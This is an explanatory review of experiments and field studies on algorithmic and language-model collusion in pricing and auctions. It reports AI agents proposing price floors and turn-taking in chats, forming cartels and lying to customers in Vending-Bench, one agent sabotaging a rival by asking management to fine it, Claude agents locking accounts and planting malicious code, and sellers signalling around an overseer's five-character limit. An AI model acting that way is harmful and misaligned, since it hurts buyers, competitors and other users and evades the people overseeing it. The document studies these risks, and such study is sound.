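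Agrawal and colleagues themselves suggest that sellers under pressure may simply be more reluctant to lower prices. They ran three of the four combinations of threat and channel, but left out the threat without the channel, which is needed to find out how much of the effect was collusion. If sellers in that condition still traded at about 96, the threat would explain the price by itself. If they traded at about 88, as they did with neither the threat nor the channel, the threat would have raised the price only because sellers could talk.

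The experiment also tested the effect of oversight, with and without the chief executive's message. An overseer, also a language model, read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew they could lose their licence for colluding. If the overseer detected strong collusion, all later messages were limited to five characters. With the overseer alone, the average price fell to 86.24, lower than without a channel. With both the overseer and the chief executive's message, it was 96.16, practically the same as with the message alone. Sellers restricted to five characters often kept signalling, for example with a single downward arrow that could mean "lower your ask". Such messages are still communication between competitors, so they can be explicit collusion if the other sellers understand them.

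### Price floors over an optional chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers many more models but measures less. In its experiment, three buyers and three sellers traded in sealed-bid auctions of eight rounds each, with trades again priced at the midpoint between bid and ask. Agents had an optional chat, described to them as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt didn't mention coordination.

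Sellers running on each of the 13 models tested proposed common prices in the chat. A Gemini 2.5 Pro seller wrote, "Fellow sellers, let's establish a high price floor from the start." A Grok 4 seller said it would ask 90 and requested 91 or more from the other two. Some other sellers proposed taking turns to win.

OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 varied widely:

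| Developer | Games scored 7 or higher, by model |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 57% (Qwen-3 235B) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4), 32% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| DeepSeek | 71% (R1), 26% (V3) |
| Google | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Mistral | 47% (Medium 3) |
| OpenAI | 62% (o4-mini), 51% (o3), 23% (GPT-4o) |
| xAI | 75% (Grok 4), 30% (Grok 3 Mini), 19% (Grok 3) |

The messages between sellers are the clearest examples of attempted explicit collusion in these experiments. When a seller proposes a minimum price and asks the others to agree, researchers don't have to infer its strategy from prices.

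The percentages are much less reliable than the quotations. The only judge was o3, which was also one of the models being tested, and the post reports no check of its scores against human readers. o3 also counted some conduct as collusion that looks more like haggling. In games where sellers couldn't write to other sellers, some wrote to buyers. A Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly confirmed with a buyer that it would ask 40, the buyer would bid 64 and they would trade at 52. This gets around the sealed bids, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in most ordinary trade. A DeepSeek R1 seller that scored 10 had told its buyer that they should undercut the others, which is what a sellers' cartel tries to prevent.

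The prompt may also have encouraged the agents. Each was told that it functioned "solely as an execution algorithm" and that other systems handled strategy and risk checks. An agent could reasonably conclude that staying within the law was somebody else's job. The post doesn't compare this wording with neutral wording, so its effect is unknown.

The paper also doesn't report prices from games with no chat at all. The sellers clearly tried to fix prices, and some congratulated each other on raising them, but without that baseline we can't tell how much their messages raised prices. The baseline matters because coordination doesn't always increase earnings. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the sellers coordinated frequently and earned less.

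### Agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench, a test by the research company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, manages stock, sets prices and deals with complaints. *From Bankruptcy to Cartel Leader*, a blog post about the test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model secretly agreed with rival agents to keep prices high, lied to customers and reached a record balance of $8,017.

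The cartel probably did not produce the record of $8,017. Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a Bulgarian article about later models, explains that Vending-Bench 2 tests a single agent and that a separate version called Arena has several agents compete. A model with no rivals cannot form a cartel, so if the $8,017 came from the single-agent test, it measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and not the profits from price-fixing.

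According to the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each ran a machine on the same simulated street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water that cost the sellers $1.50, and the other two agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14 and took all the customers that day, leaving Claude Opus 5 with no water sales. When Claude Opus 5 matched the price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine and disqualify its rival.

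The sellers faced the same incentives as in Bertrand's market with identical products. The one-cent cut reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's margin on each bottle by about 1.5 percent and won it every buyer. Talking let the sellers agree on a price immediately, but it did not make undercutting unprofitable. Claude Opus 5 only matched the cut, which may well have been too mild to deter another one.

Pogled.info also reports that Claude Opus 5 started or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena runs and broke 11 written agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 offered to supply the other machines at a discount if they kept to its minimum retail prices, and threatened a price war when they refused. These are second-hand figures from six runs, so the ranking of the models deserves little weight. If the account is accurate, the agreements were explicit, and a written agreement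 to fix prices can matter legally even if the parties break it the same day.

The agents' only goal was to have the highest possible balance after a simulated year, and the article describes no boss threatening to shut them down. A profit goal and a way to write to competitors were apparently enough for them to try price-fixing, and the LessWrong games also suggest this. But a profit goal already puts some pressure on an agent, and neither experiment varied the strength of the goal.

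### Price floors after the messages stop

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded, failed to coordinate and sabotaged each other. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026) makes clear that the sabotage came from a separate programming experiment, which did not involve prices. Three agents had to convert the same software into three different languages, and none knew about the others. Each took the others' changes for interference, and they went on to lock accounts and plant malicious code.

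In the pricing games, the agents coordinated on price floors even without direct communication. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the research, adds that they did so through public signals. It links this to the similar behavior of agents built on the same model, since agents that make nearly the same decisions have less need to discuss them.

This suggests that a common price floor doesn't depend on a message channel. The double auction suggests the opposite, since GPT-4.1 sellers without messages stopped asking for more than 90 after about 10 rounds. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because sellers can coordinate on a price floor that everyone can see without exchanging messages, whereas the auction sellers faced buyers who countered with their own bids.

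The Space Lab's wording also leaves unclear how the messages were removed, which affects how to interpret the high prices. If the agents had agreed on a price floor in writing before losing the channel, the high prices could be the result of that explicit agreement. If they had never been able to exchange messages, the floor would be tacit collusion at most, and only if they expected rivals to punish a lower price. The two cases could look identical in the price data. Researchers could force a price cut to test whether the floor was being enforced, but they would need the message record to determine whether the agents had agreed to it.

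## Low bids and turn-taking in repeated auctions

Buyers in an auction can also collude, by bidding less than they would under competition, at the auctioneer's expense. Language-model bidders have kept bids low in a few experiments, most clearly when prompts pointed out the benefit of low bids. There is much less evidence that they take turns winning. Models have proposed taking turns to each other over a chat channel, but no experiment seems to have shown it without messages.

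### What two bidders gain by holding back

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1. As with price cuts in Bertrand's market, each has a reason to outbid the other slightly until the bids reach 1, where neither earns anything. If both stick to some lower bid, they share the difference between that bid and the item's value.

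In the simplest form of bid suppression, both bidders make the same low bid and a random tie-break picks the winner. In bid rotation, they take turns winning. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, derive how patient bidders must be to sustain each plan, assuming that any breach leads to permanent competition. Their formulas give the figures below for bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid.

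| Plan | Format | The two bids | Auctioneer receives | Average profit per bidder | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Either | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | none |
| Equal low bids | First-price | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| Take turns | First-price | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Equal low bids | Second-price | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| Take turns | Second-price | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.03 |

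When both bidders make equal low bids in the first-price auction, one that raises its bid to 0.10 wins for certain and earns 0.90 instead of an expected 0.475. It then earns 0.45 less in every later round than if it had kept its bid low. Turn-taking requires more patience because a bidder earns nothing when it is due to lose, but would have an even chance of earning 0.90 if it matched its rival's bid of 0.10.

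Turn-taking needs less information than equal low bids, however. A bidder that learns only whether it won can't tell whether it lost a tie-break or a rival cheated, so equal low bids work only if bidders see each other's bids. With turn-taking, a bidder that loses when it was due to win knows at once that something is wrong.

Turn-taking is very easy in a second-price auction. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 but pays only 0.05, while its rival would have to pay 0.95 to win the item. In theory, turn-taking should be more common in second-price auctions, and equal low bids should be about as common in both formats.

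Bidders that can pay each other can also hold a private auction first, send only its winner to bid seriously, and share the gains. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* describes this arrangement, the "strong" cartel of McAfee and McMillan. The language-model bidders discussed here could not pay each other.

### Low bids from Q-learning programs

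Banchio and Skrzypacz tested the two formats with pairs of Q-learning programs. Every item was worth 1 to both programs. Each run had a million auctions, and there were 1,000 runs for each format. After each auction, a program learned only whether it had won and what it earned. It kept no record of past auctions, so it could not take turns or carry out a threat.

In second-price auctions the programs competed fully, and the auctioneer received 0.95 on average, compared with 0.24 in first-price auctions. Under the theory above, equal low bids are about equally easy to sustain in both formats, so it does not predict this difference.

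Their explanation depends on what the winner does after one program abandons a shared low bid. Suppose both bid 0.30, which earns each 0.35 on average, and one then finds that it does better at 0.35. The other starts losing and tries different bids. If it also settles on 0.35, each earns only 0.325. Both programs still have a higher payoff estimate stored for 0.30, so they eventually return to it. The winner of a first-price auction also has a reason to lower its bid to just above its rival's, but in a second-price auction the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no reason to lower it and bids only rise.

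The researchers tested other explanations. Limiting the programs to small changes in their bids made little difference. Second-price bidders that started at 0.40 raised their bids back to the competitive level. But when the researchers built in a push towards lower bids, second-price bidders often ended up below that level too.

First-price bids rose to about 0.90 when the programs also learned the lowest bid that would have won and used it to calculate what every other bid would have earned. A program bidding 0.35 could now calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so it had no reason to return to that bid. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

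Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could backfire with cleverer bidders, which could use it to monitor each other. American spectrum auctions had a similar problem with human bidders. According to *Minimalist Market Design (2024)*, rules that made the auctions more transparent and flexible also enabled tacit collusion. The regulator responded by having bidders click on listed amounts instead of typing their own, and by letting each bidder withdraw bids in at most two rounds.

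The gap between auction formats may not be general either. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid (2023)* found that format had a negligible effect with Q-learning bidders and that the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with another family of learning algorithms, while first-price auctions raised more with algorithms that pace their spending.

### GPT-4 as a bidder

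In March 2024, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into a first-price auction modelled on this one. The agents worked like the pricing agents Fish and colleagues had built. The item was worth the same to both agents, at 1, 3.2 or 10 depending on the run. Ties were settled at random. The loser saw the winning bid, and the winner saw the lowest bid that would have won.

The two prompt prefixes asked for long-run profit and encouraged exploration. They differed in one reminder:

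- A1 adds that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)".
- A2 adds that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction".

Each prefix had 12 runs of 300 rounds, and both bidders in a run were given the same prefix. Bidders given A1 often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 0.115 of that value per round, while those given A2 bid close to the full value and earned 0.006. The difference in profit is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

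One bidder wins each auction, so the auctioneer receives whatever part of the value the bidders don't keep as profit. The two A1 bidders together earned 0.23 of the value, so the winner paid about 77 percent of it on average. Under A2 the winner paid almost 99 percent. Bidders that kept their bids near zero would each have earned 0.5, so the A1 bidders earned a little under a quarter of the available profit.

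### A reminder or a strategy

The reminder evidently has a large effect, since it is the only difference between the two prefixes. A2 is the auction counterpart of the pricing prefix P2, which reminded sellers that undercutting wins customers. P2 sellers still kept prices about halfway to the monopoly level, whereas A2 bidders competed away nearly everything. So the claim that agents avoid competition even when the prompt nudges them towards it doesn't hold in auctions.

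A nudge could be so powerful here because, against a rival that bids the full value, every bid up to that value earns nothing, so profit doesn't help a bidder choose among them. An A2 bidder loses nothing by staying at the full value or by trying lower bids for a while, but its prompt gives it less reason to try them.

The reminder alone can't explain the low prices for A1, though. If one bidder followed the hint and bid 0.50, a rival that wanted more profit could win every item at 0.51. For the winner to pay only 77 percent of the value on average, both bidders must often have passed up chances to outbid each other. They might have been avoiding retaliation or just slow to respond.

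An example prompt from the experiment fits the second possibility better. The agent bid 0.90 in the first round and won, then saw that 0.30 would have been enough. It noted that competition seemed low, bid 0.40 in the second round and lost to a bid of 0.50. The agent was lowering its bid to avoid overpaying, much as the Q-learning programs did, and it did not propose cooperation in its notes. However, the first two rounds are weak evidence of how agents behave by round 250.

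Fish and colleagues didn't repeat their implantation trials or their price regression for the auctions, and they never forced a bidder to raise its bid. A run with neither reminder would show which of the two changed behaviour, and pairing an A1 bidder with an A2 bidder would show whether low bids persist against a rival that tries to win. In a forced-deviation test, slightly outbidding the raised bid wouldn't count as punishment, because an ordinary competitor would do the same. The response would have to go further, for example by rising to the full value for a few rounds and then coming back down.

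In the A1 result, GPT-4 had the same information that raised Q-learning bids to 0.90, but it still paid less. This feedback shows both bids, which agents also need to see to sustain equal low bids. Nobody has run the same GPT-4 agents with the rival's bid hidden, so it is unclear whether the information raised or lowered their bids.

### Later bidding experiments

Yao and colleagues used a prompt that went much further than A1. In their network game, each Gemini Pro agent received a share of a resource in proportion to its bid and paid its full bid whatever its share. At the Nash equilibrium for two equal agents, each would bid 0.50 and earn 0.50. If both bid 0.10 instead, they would keep the same shares and each earn 0.90.

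The prompt explained this advantage and told the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Over three trials of 10 rounds each, the agents lowered their bids and ended near their best joint outcome. In one round an agent kept its bid at 0.10 although its rival had bid 0.20, reasoning that the rival would soon see the signal and follow. Under the game's formula the agent had an incentive to bid higher, since the best reply to a bid of 0.10 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21.

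This shows that a model can carry out a plan for suppressing bids, but the researchers supplied the plan. Agents told to care only about the current round settled at the Nash bids. Agents asked to maximize total profit over many rounds, but not given the plan, changed their bids very slowly, and their final bids depended on their first random moves. In larger groups, agents given the plan approached the best joint outcome only if they could see each individual bid, not just the total, as the theory suggests.

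Tolety, in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, offers better evidence that bidders can coordinate without being told how. Several language models that couldn't communicate took part in repeated Dutch auctions, in which a platform posts a payout and bidders decide when to accept it. When there were few bidders, they consistently did better than competition predicts, but outcomes returned to competitive levels as more joined. Some models settled on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, as the incentives favored. Both are ways of coordinating on timing rather than agreeing whose turn it is to win.

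Procurement auctions, where the lowest offer wins, are a natural place to look for turn-taking because the same few suppliers often bid against each other repeatedly. In *ProcureGym (2026)*, language-model firms bid to supply drugs in a simulation of national bulk purchasing, and their bids varied with their own costs, as the bids of competing firms would. *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game* studied first-price public procurement with reinforcement-learning bidders and found that awarding the contract to the lowest offer was generally resistant to tacit coordination.

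### Taking turns to win

Human bidders can keep bids low or take turns winning without talking. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran repeated auctions of several items at once. Bidders often managed to collude, which could require signalling, splitting the market or rotating bids. In the one-off auctions of *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (2017), communication alone lowered prices only a little, but when bidders could also pay each other, over 70 percent of the items sold for about the minimum price.

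The only explicit turn-taking by language models comes from the LessWrong experiment with an optional chat, also titled *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*. Most of the agents that proposed it were sellers, so they were taking turns to sell at a high price rather than to buy at a low one. A GPT-4o seller offered to ask 70 while its rival asked 71, and to let the rival win the next round. An o4-mini seller proposed the same arrangement at 79 and 80. A Grok 4 seller named the order in which the other two would follow.

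These messages clearly propose rotation, but the post doesn't count how often the sellers then kept to the proposals. The rotation label also came from o3, the model that judged the games, and o3 used it loosely. It credited a Gemini 2.5 Pro seller with a rotation scheme for asks of 65, 66 and 67 that the seller said "guarantees three high-priced trades", but sellers aren't taking turns if all three trade in the same round.

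Even a full record of winners would have to be compared with chance to show turn-taking. If two bidders always tie and a random draw decides, the winner changes about 150 times in 300 auctions, and between about 133 and 166 times in 95 percent of runs. Strict rotation would produce 299 changes. The games with a chat lasted only eight rounds, and two evenly matched sellers would alternate perfectly by chance in one of every 128 games that short.

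Alternation can also come from ordinary learning. A winner that has overpaid lowers its bid and a loser raises its own, so the other bidder wins the next round without anyone having given up a turn, as happened in GPT-4's first two rounds. In a real rotation, a bidder that had just won would let the other win next, even when it could see that a slightly higher bid would win again. To find out whether bidders enforce the order, a researcher would have to make one bidder win out of turn and see how the other responds.

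Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested for tacit collusion among reinforcement-learning power generators that could see market prices but not each other's bids. They made one generator maximize its immediate profit and checked whether the others bid more aggressively for a while and then stopped. They also retrained the generators with little memory and little weight on future profit. Some of the high-profit outcomes looked like tacit collusion by these tests and others did not. Researchers could run the same tests on language-model bidders, changing only the prompt instead of retraining.

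## How far simulated markets resemble real ones

Nobody has yet measured whether language-model pricing agents raise prices in a real market. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using these agents too recently to produce public data at scale. The evidence so far is indirect, and comes from comparing the simulations with real markets and from studying what happened when firms adopted older pricing software. This evidence makes higher prices plausible where a few sellers can watch each other's prices, but it supports few conclusions about most other markets.

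### What the simulations leave out

In the basic experiment by Fish and colleagues, two sellers with one product each set prices for 300 rounds and could see each other's past prices. Later experiments relaxed some of these conditions, usually one at a time.

| Typical simulation | Typical real market | Likely bias in the simulated price |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, rarely more than five | Often more | Too high |
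| No new sellers can enter | High profits attract newcomers | Too high |
| Demand is stable | Demand changes with seasons, fashions and local events | Probably too high, because sellers can easily tell a rival's price cut from a slump |
| Sellers see every rival price after each round | Some prices are public, others include private discounts | Too high where discounts are private |
| A few hundred rounds | Years of trading | Unclear |
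| One product per seller | Hundreds or thousands | Probably too high, because of the cost of calling the model |
| No person approves prices | Staff can often reject a price | Probably too high when the price is a mistake, otherwise unclear |
| Buyers see every offer at no cost | Many buyers compare only a few | Too low, although the competitive price would also be higher |

Entry by new sellers may matter most over several years. Suppose two sellers hold the logit duopoly's monopoly price of 1.92 and a third arrives with an equally good product. Under the logit formula, the newcomer would do best to charge about 1.59. It would then earn 34 a round, and the other two would drop from 34 to 14 each. If all three competed, each would earn 12. A newcomer with overheads of 20 a round would therefore stay out of the competitive market but enter the high-priced one, unless it expected a price war.

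Fixed rounds could bias the result the other way, because a simulated seller that cuts its price keeps its advantage for a whole round. If a round is a day, the best cut from the monopoly price gains the seller 7.42. A real competitor that noticed and matched the cut within an hour would reduce that gain to about 0.31. Where prices are public and easy to change, real sellers may have less reason to undercut than simulated ones.

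The effect of the experiments' length is harder to judge. Some GPT-5.2 sellers were still lowering their prices when their runs ended at round 100, so longer runs might have ended closer to competitive prices. But sellers with more time could also learn to anticipate each other better.

The agents that set the highest prices cost more to run, which gives firms a reason not to use them. A shop with 10,000 products would need 10,000 model calls a day to reprice each product daily. The summary agent of Bichler and colleagues, which set prices near cost against a copy of itself, calls the model only once every 25 rounds, so it would need about 400 calls a day.

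A person who approves prices would probably catch a model's large pricing mistakes more often than collusion that makes both sellers money. High prices that result from such mistakes are therefore less likely to last outside the laboratory. The two GPT-5.2 sellers that settled at 2.56 would each have sold about 9 units a round, compared with 47 under competition, and most shopkeepers would notice such low sales. At 1.80, shopkeepers would see healthy profits and have little reason to intervene.

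### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), examined German petrol stations using frequent price data from the whole country. Pricing software, none of it a language model, became widely available to the stations in 2017. One product, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, used neural networks and took in competitors' prices, past sales and conditions such as the weather.

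The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in three things: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within eight weeks. About 30 percent of stations qualified, most of them from mid-2017.

Well-run stations might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn good margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision affects whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with how well the station is run.

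| Stations compared | Change in margin over the wholesale price |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.7 cents a litre, about 9% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No clear change |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | No change |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +2.2 cents a litre, about 28% |

A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay about €1.10 more in a two-station market where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. The 2024 journal version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* found that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all the stations adopted it.

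If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors, but they did not. Assad and colleagues also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and they took the delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned to collude tacitly.

The year-long delay doesn't closely match the Q-learning experiments. A station that changed its price every hour would make 8,760 changes in a year, about 1 percent of the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed on average. The commercial software started with historical data, so it could have learned faster, but it must have learned differently from those programs. Station owners may also have spent that year adjusting the software's settings.

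The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers predicted adoption from local broadband quality instead of brand decisions, their estimates were about five times as large. They also had no equivalent of a forced price cut with which to test whether stations were punishing each other. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any brand or software company.

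### Higher margins without punishment

Pricing software can also raise prices by misestimating demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) explains how this error arises when firms ignore competitors' prices in their estimates, as the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's study do. Suppose a firm loses 2 sales when it raises its price by 1, and gains 1 sale when its rival does the same. If both raise their prices by 1 together, the firm loses only 1 sale. It concludes that buyers care half as much about price as they do, and charges too much.

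Baek and colleagues proved that such firms can drift up to the monopoly price even if they begin by trying prices independently, as long as they start with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price. The firms' adjustments then make their prices move together, which keeps the mistake going.

Baek and colleagues also simulated these firms in a model of the rental market around Boston, with different kinds of apartments and tenants, and prices again rose above the Nash level. Modeling a real market is a good way to make a simulation more realistic, and researchers could put language-model agents into the same one. But Baek and colleagues chose the landlords' costs so that observed rents would be the Nash prices. Their simulation therefore can't show whether actual rents were already too high.

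This explanation probably doesn't fit Pricecast Fuel, which did take competitors' prices into account. Still, it shows why a rise in margins after several firms adopt software is weak evidence of punishment.

### Job advertisements and markups

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, used online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 to study AI pricing across the American economy, because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. They counted a job as an AI-pricing job if its advertisement required AI skills, such as machine learning, and contained the word "pricing". These jobs grew more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs, but the share peaked at only about 1.5 percent, in 2021.

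Firms that advertised AI-pricing jobs had faster growth in sales, employment, assets and markups between 2010 and 2023. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) associates each additional percentage point in the share of AI-pricing jobs with 0.3 percent more cumulative markup growth.

The study provides very little evidence about collusion. It reports correlations, and firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt AI pricing. Its own explanation is a model in which a monopolist uses AI to learn what its customers will pay, so markups rise without any competitors. Job advertisements are also a rough measure of adoption, since the firm with the most advertisements for AI pricing was Deloitte, a consultancy that may have been hiring people to work on its clients' prices. The data end before language-model pricing agents could have had much effect.

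### Where language models already help to set prices

There are a few known deployments of language models themselves, but no comparable data on prices. Much of the publicity concerns plans and experiments, which fall well short of letting a model set prices. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), for example, cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 90 percent of retail executives at Fortune 500 companies had begun experimenting with generative AI, with pricing and promotions among the priorities.

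Researchers describe four more specific cases:

| Case | What the AI does | Who decides the price |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Air Lines | Helps determine part of its domestic fares, using generative AI | Unclear |
| Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand platform | Recommends prices to sellers in real time | The seller |
| Project Vend, run by Anthropic | Runs pricing in a small real shop | Claude |
| Merchant-agent blueprints | Prepare price changes and promotions | A human operator, who approves them |

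Keppo and colleagues describe Delta and Project Vend, Cao and Hu describe Xianyu, and Bichler and colleagues describe the blueprints. The blueprints are designs that AI vendors offer to merchants, so they show what a merchant could install but not how many have. Delta's announcement concerned "generative AI", which could mean anything from a language model that chooses fares to one that helps analysts use conventional software.

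Of the four cases, only Project Vend clearly gave a language model authority over prices. It was a single shop and, unlike the simulated businesses in Vending-Bench, did not compete with other shops run by models. So none of the four is known to involve two language-model agents setting prices against each other without human approval, as most of the experiments do.

Xianyu may be the most relevant case, even though its sellers make the final decision. Someone selling one used bicycle has no future sales to protect and no practical way to punish a competitor, so the theory of repeated games gives little reason to expect high prices. But many sellers of similar goods can get advice from the same model. If that model tends to recommend high prices, its advice could raise all their prices at once.

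### One adviser for many sellers

Cao and Hu model this possibility in a market where two sellers choose between a high and a low price. They both follow advice from the same language model, whose developer periodically retrains it on their results. The payoffs depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how profitable the high price is. At r = 1.5 they are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
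|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

*Profit of the seller in each row.*

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a seller always earns 0.5 more by charging the low price.

In each round, the language model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which applies to both sellers. The *propensity*, θ, is the probability of the high-price mode. The *output fidelity*, ρ, is the probability that a seller's advice matches the mode. Retraining raises θ if high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, and lowers it otherwise.

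When θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, a seller who gets high-price advice has a rival who gets the same advice 82 percent of the time. High-price advice then earns 2.73 on average and low-price advice 2.27, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. Retraining attributes the higher profits to the advice itself, but they came from the rival receiving the same advice. A seller who ignored high-price advice and charged the low price would have earned 3.23 on average.

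High prices can last only if the fidelity is above a threshold:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

At r = 1.5, the fidelity threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices, while at higher fidelity the result depends on its initial propensity to recommend high prices. With a fidelity of 0.9, for example, a propensity that starts above about 0.08 moves to about 0.92. Sellers then charge the high price 84 percent of the time and earn 2.84 on average, close to the 3 they would earn from perfect coordination. The occasional low prices make the pattern harder to detect.

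Firms want consistent advice, so they often set a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero or nearly zero. Cao and Hu argue that this raises fidelity. Developers also retrain models infrequently, perhaps every six to twelve months. Each retraining uses a large batch of results, so a run of chance outcomes is less likely to push a model with a high initial propensity for high prices back towards low ones.

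Sellers can weaken the effect by ignoring the advice. If each seller replaced 30 percent of its recommendations with a coin toss, a fidelity of 0.9 would fall to an effective 0.78, just below the threshold. In the June 2026 revision, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that using several AI providers also pushes the market towards competition. Lee's experiments weaken the case for that remedy, because some mixtures of vendors kept prices as high as before.

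The theory depends heavily on both sellers' calls to the language model entering the same mode together. Sellers normally call the model separately, with different prompts and data. If each call entered the high-price mode independently, low-price advice would always earn 0.5 more on average, and retraining would drive prices down. Similar market conditions in both prompts could make the calls agree, but nobody has measured how strongly this happens. Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at exactly 3.00, which shows that users of one model can receive identical prices, but not that their advice rises and falls together later.

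The retraining step is also uncertain, because the developer would need to know which prices sellers charged and what they earned. Cao and Hu point to data-sharing programmes at Google, Anthropic and xAI, and suggest that sellers' continued use of a model's advice could serve as a sign of success. But the Google and Anthropic policies they cite concern consumers' conversations, and a large retailer would probably use a business service with different terms. Without retraining on sellers' results, a shared model could still recommend high prices to every seller, but no feedback loop would push them higher.

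### When buyers use agents too

Buyers increasingly ask AI agents to choose products, and those agents have predictable biases. In one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77 percent of the time.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that learn to exploit such biases. The platform decides how heavily to weight product quality and sellers' payments in its ranking. Sellers decide how much to pay for a good position and how far to tailor their descriptions to the shopping agent. The platform and sellers use Q-learning, and the shopping agent is a formula based on earlier measurements of language models. Affonso ran each condition 100 times for 20,000 rounds.

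| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

*Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.*

Buyers lose more than twice the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects added up, because the platform and the sellers make each other's tactics more effective. When the platform ranks by quality, the better sellers can afford more persuasive descriptions, which steer the agent towards good products. When sellers can buy the top positions, the same techniques help poor products, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

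Affonso also fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' tactics helped buyers even when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when the ranking ignored quality altogether. Real platforms that give quality some weight might therefore avoid the worst outcome, although a platform's own choices can also hurt buyers.

Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market. It differs from the usual kind of tacit collusion because both sides profit from the same weakness without expecting retaliation or even observing each other's strategy. The main harm is also different, since buyers get worse products for their money rather than paying prices coordinated by competing sellers.

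Shopping agents could affect price competition more directly. If they made buyers half as responsive to differences in price and quality, the parameter μ in the logit duopoly would double and the Nash price would rise from 1.47 to about 1.80. Sellers could then compete as hard as before and still charge a price that looks collusive by the old benchmark. Agents that compared more offers than people do would have the opposite effect.

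### The data that would settle it

To compare simulated markets with real ones, researchers would need to know which sellers use a language model, when each one started, which version it runs and whether a person approves its prices. They would also need prices and costs from before and after the change. Almost none of this is public. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) relied on job advertisements because it lacked direct information about which firms had adopted AI pricing.

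With such records, researchers could repeat the comparison of petrol stations. If margins also rose for sellers without competitors, better knowledge of demand would be the likely cause. If margins rose only where every competitor had adopted the software, it would probably have weakened competition. Researchers could also test Cao and Hu's theory by comparing markets where sellers share a model with markets where they use different ones.

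Firms choose when to adopt a model, so comparisons of markets before and after adoption are unreliable. Vendors' updates would allow a better comparison, because they can change the model for thousands of sellers on the same day, for reasons unrelated to any local market. If margins then changed suddenly, but only where all competitors used the updated model, it would be hard to attribute the change to demand or management.

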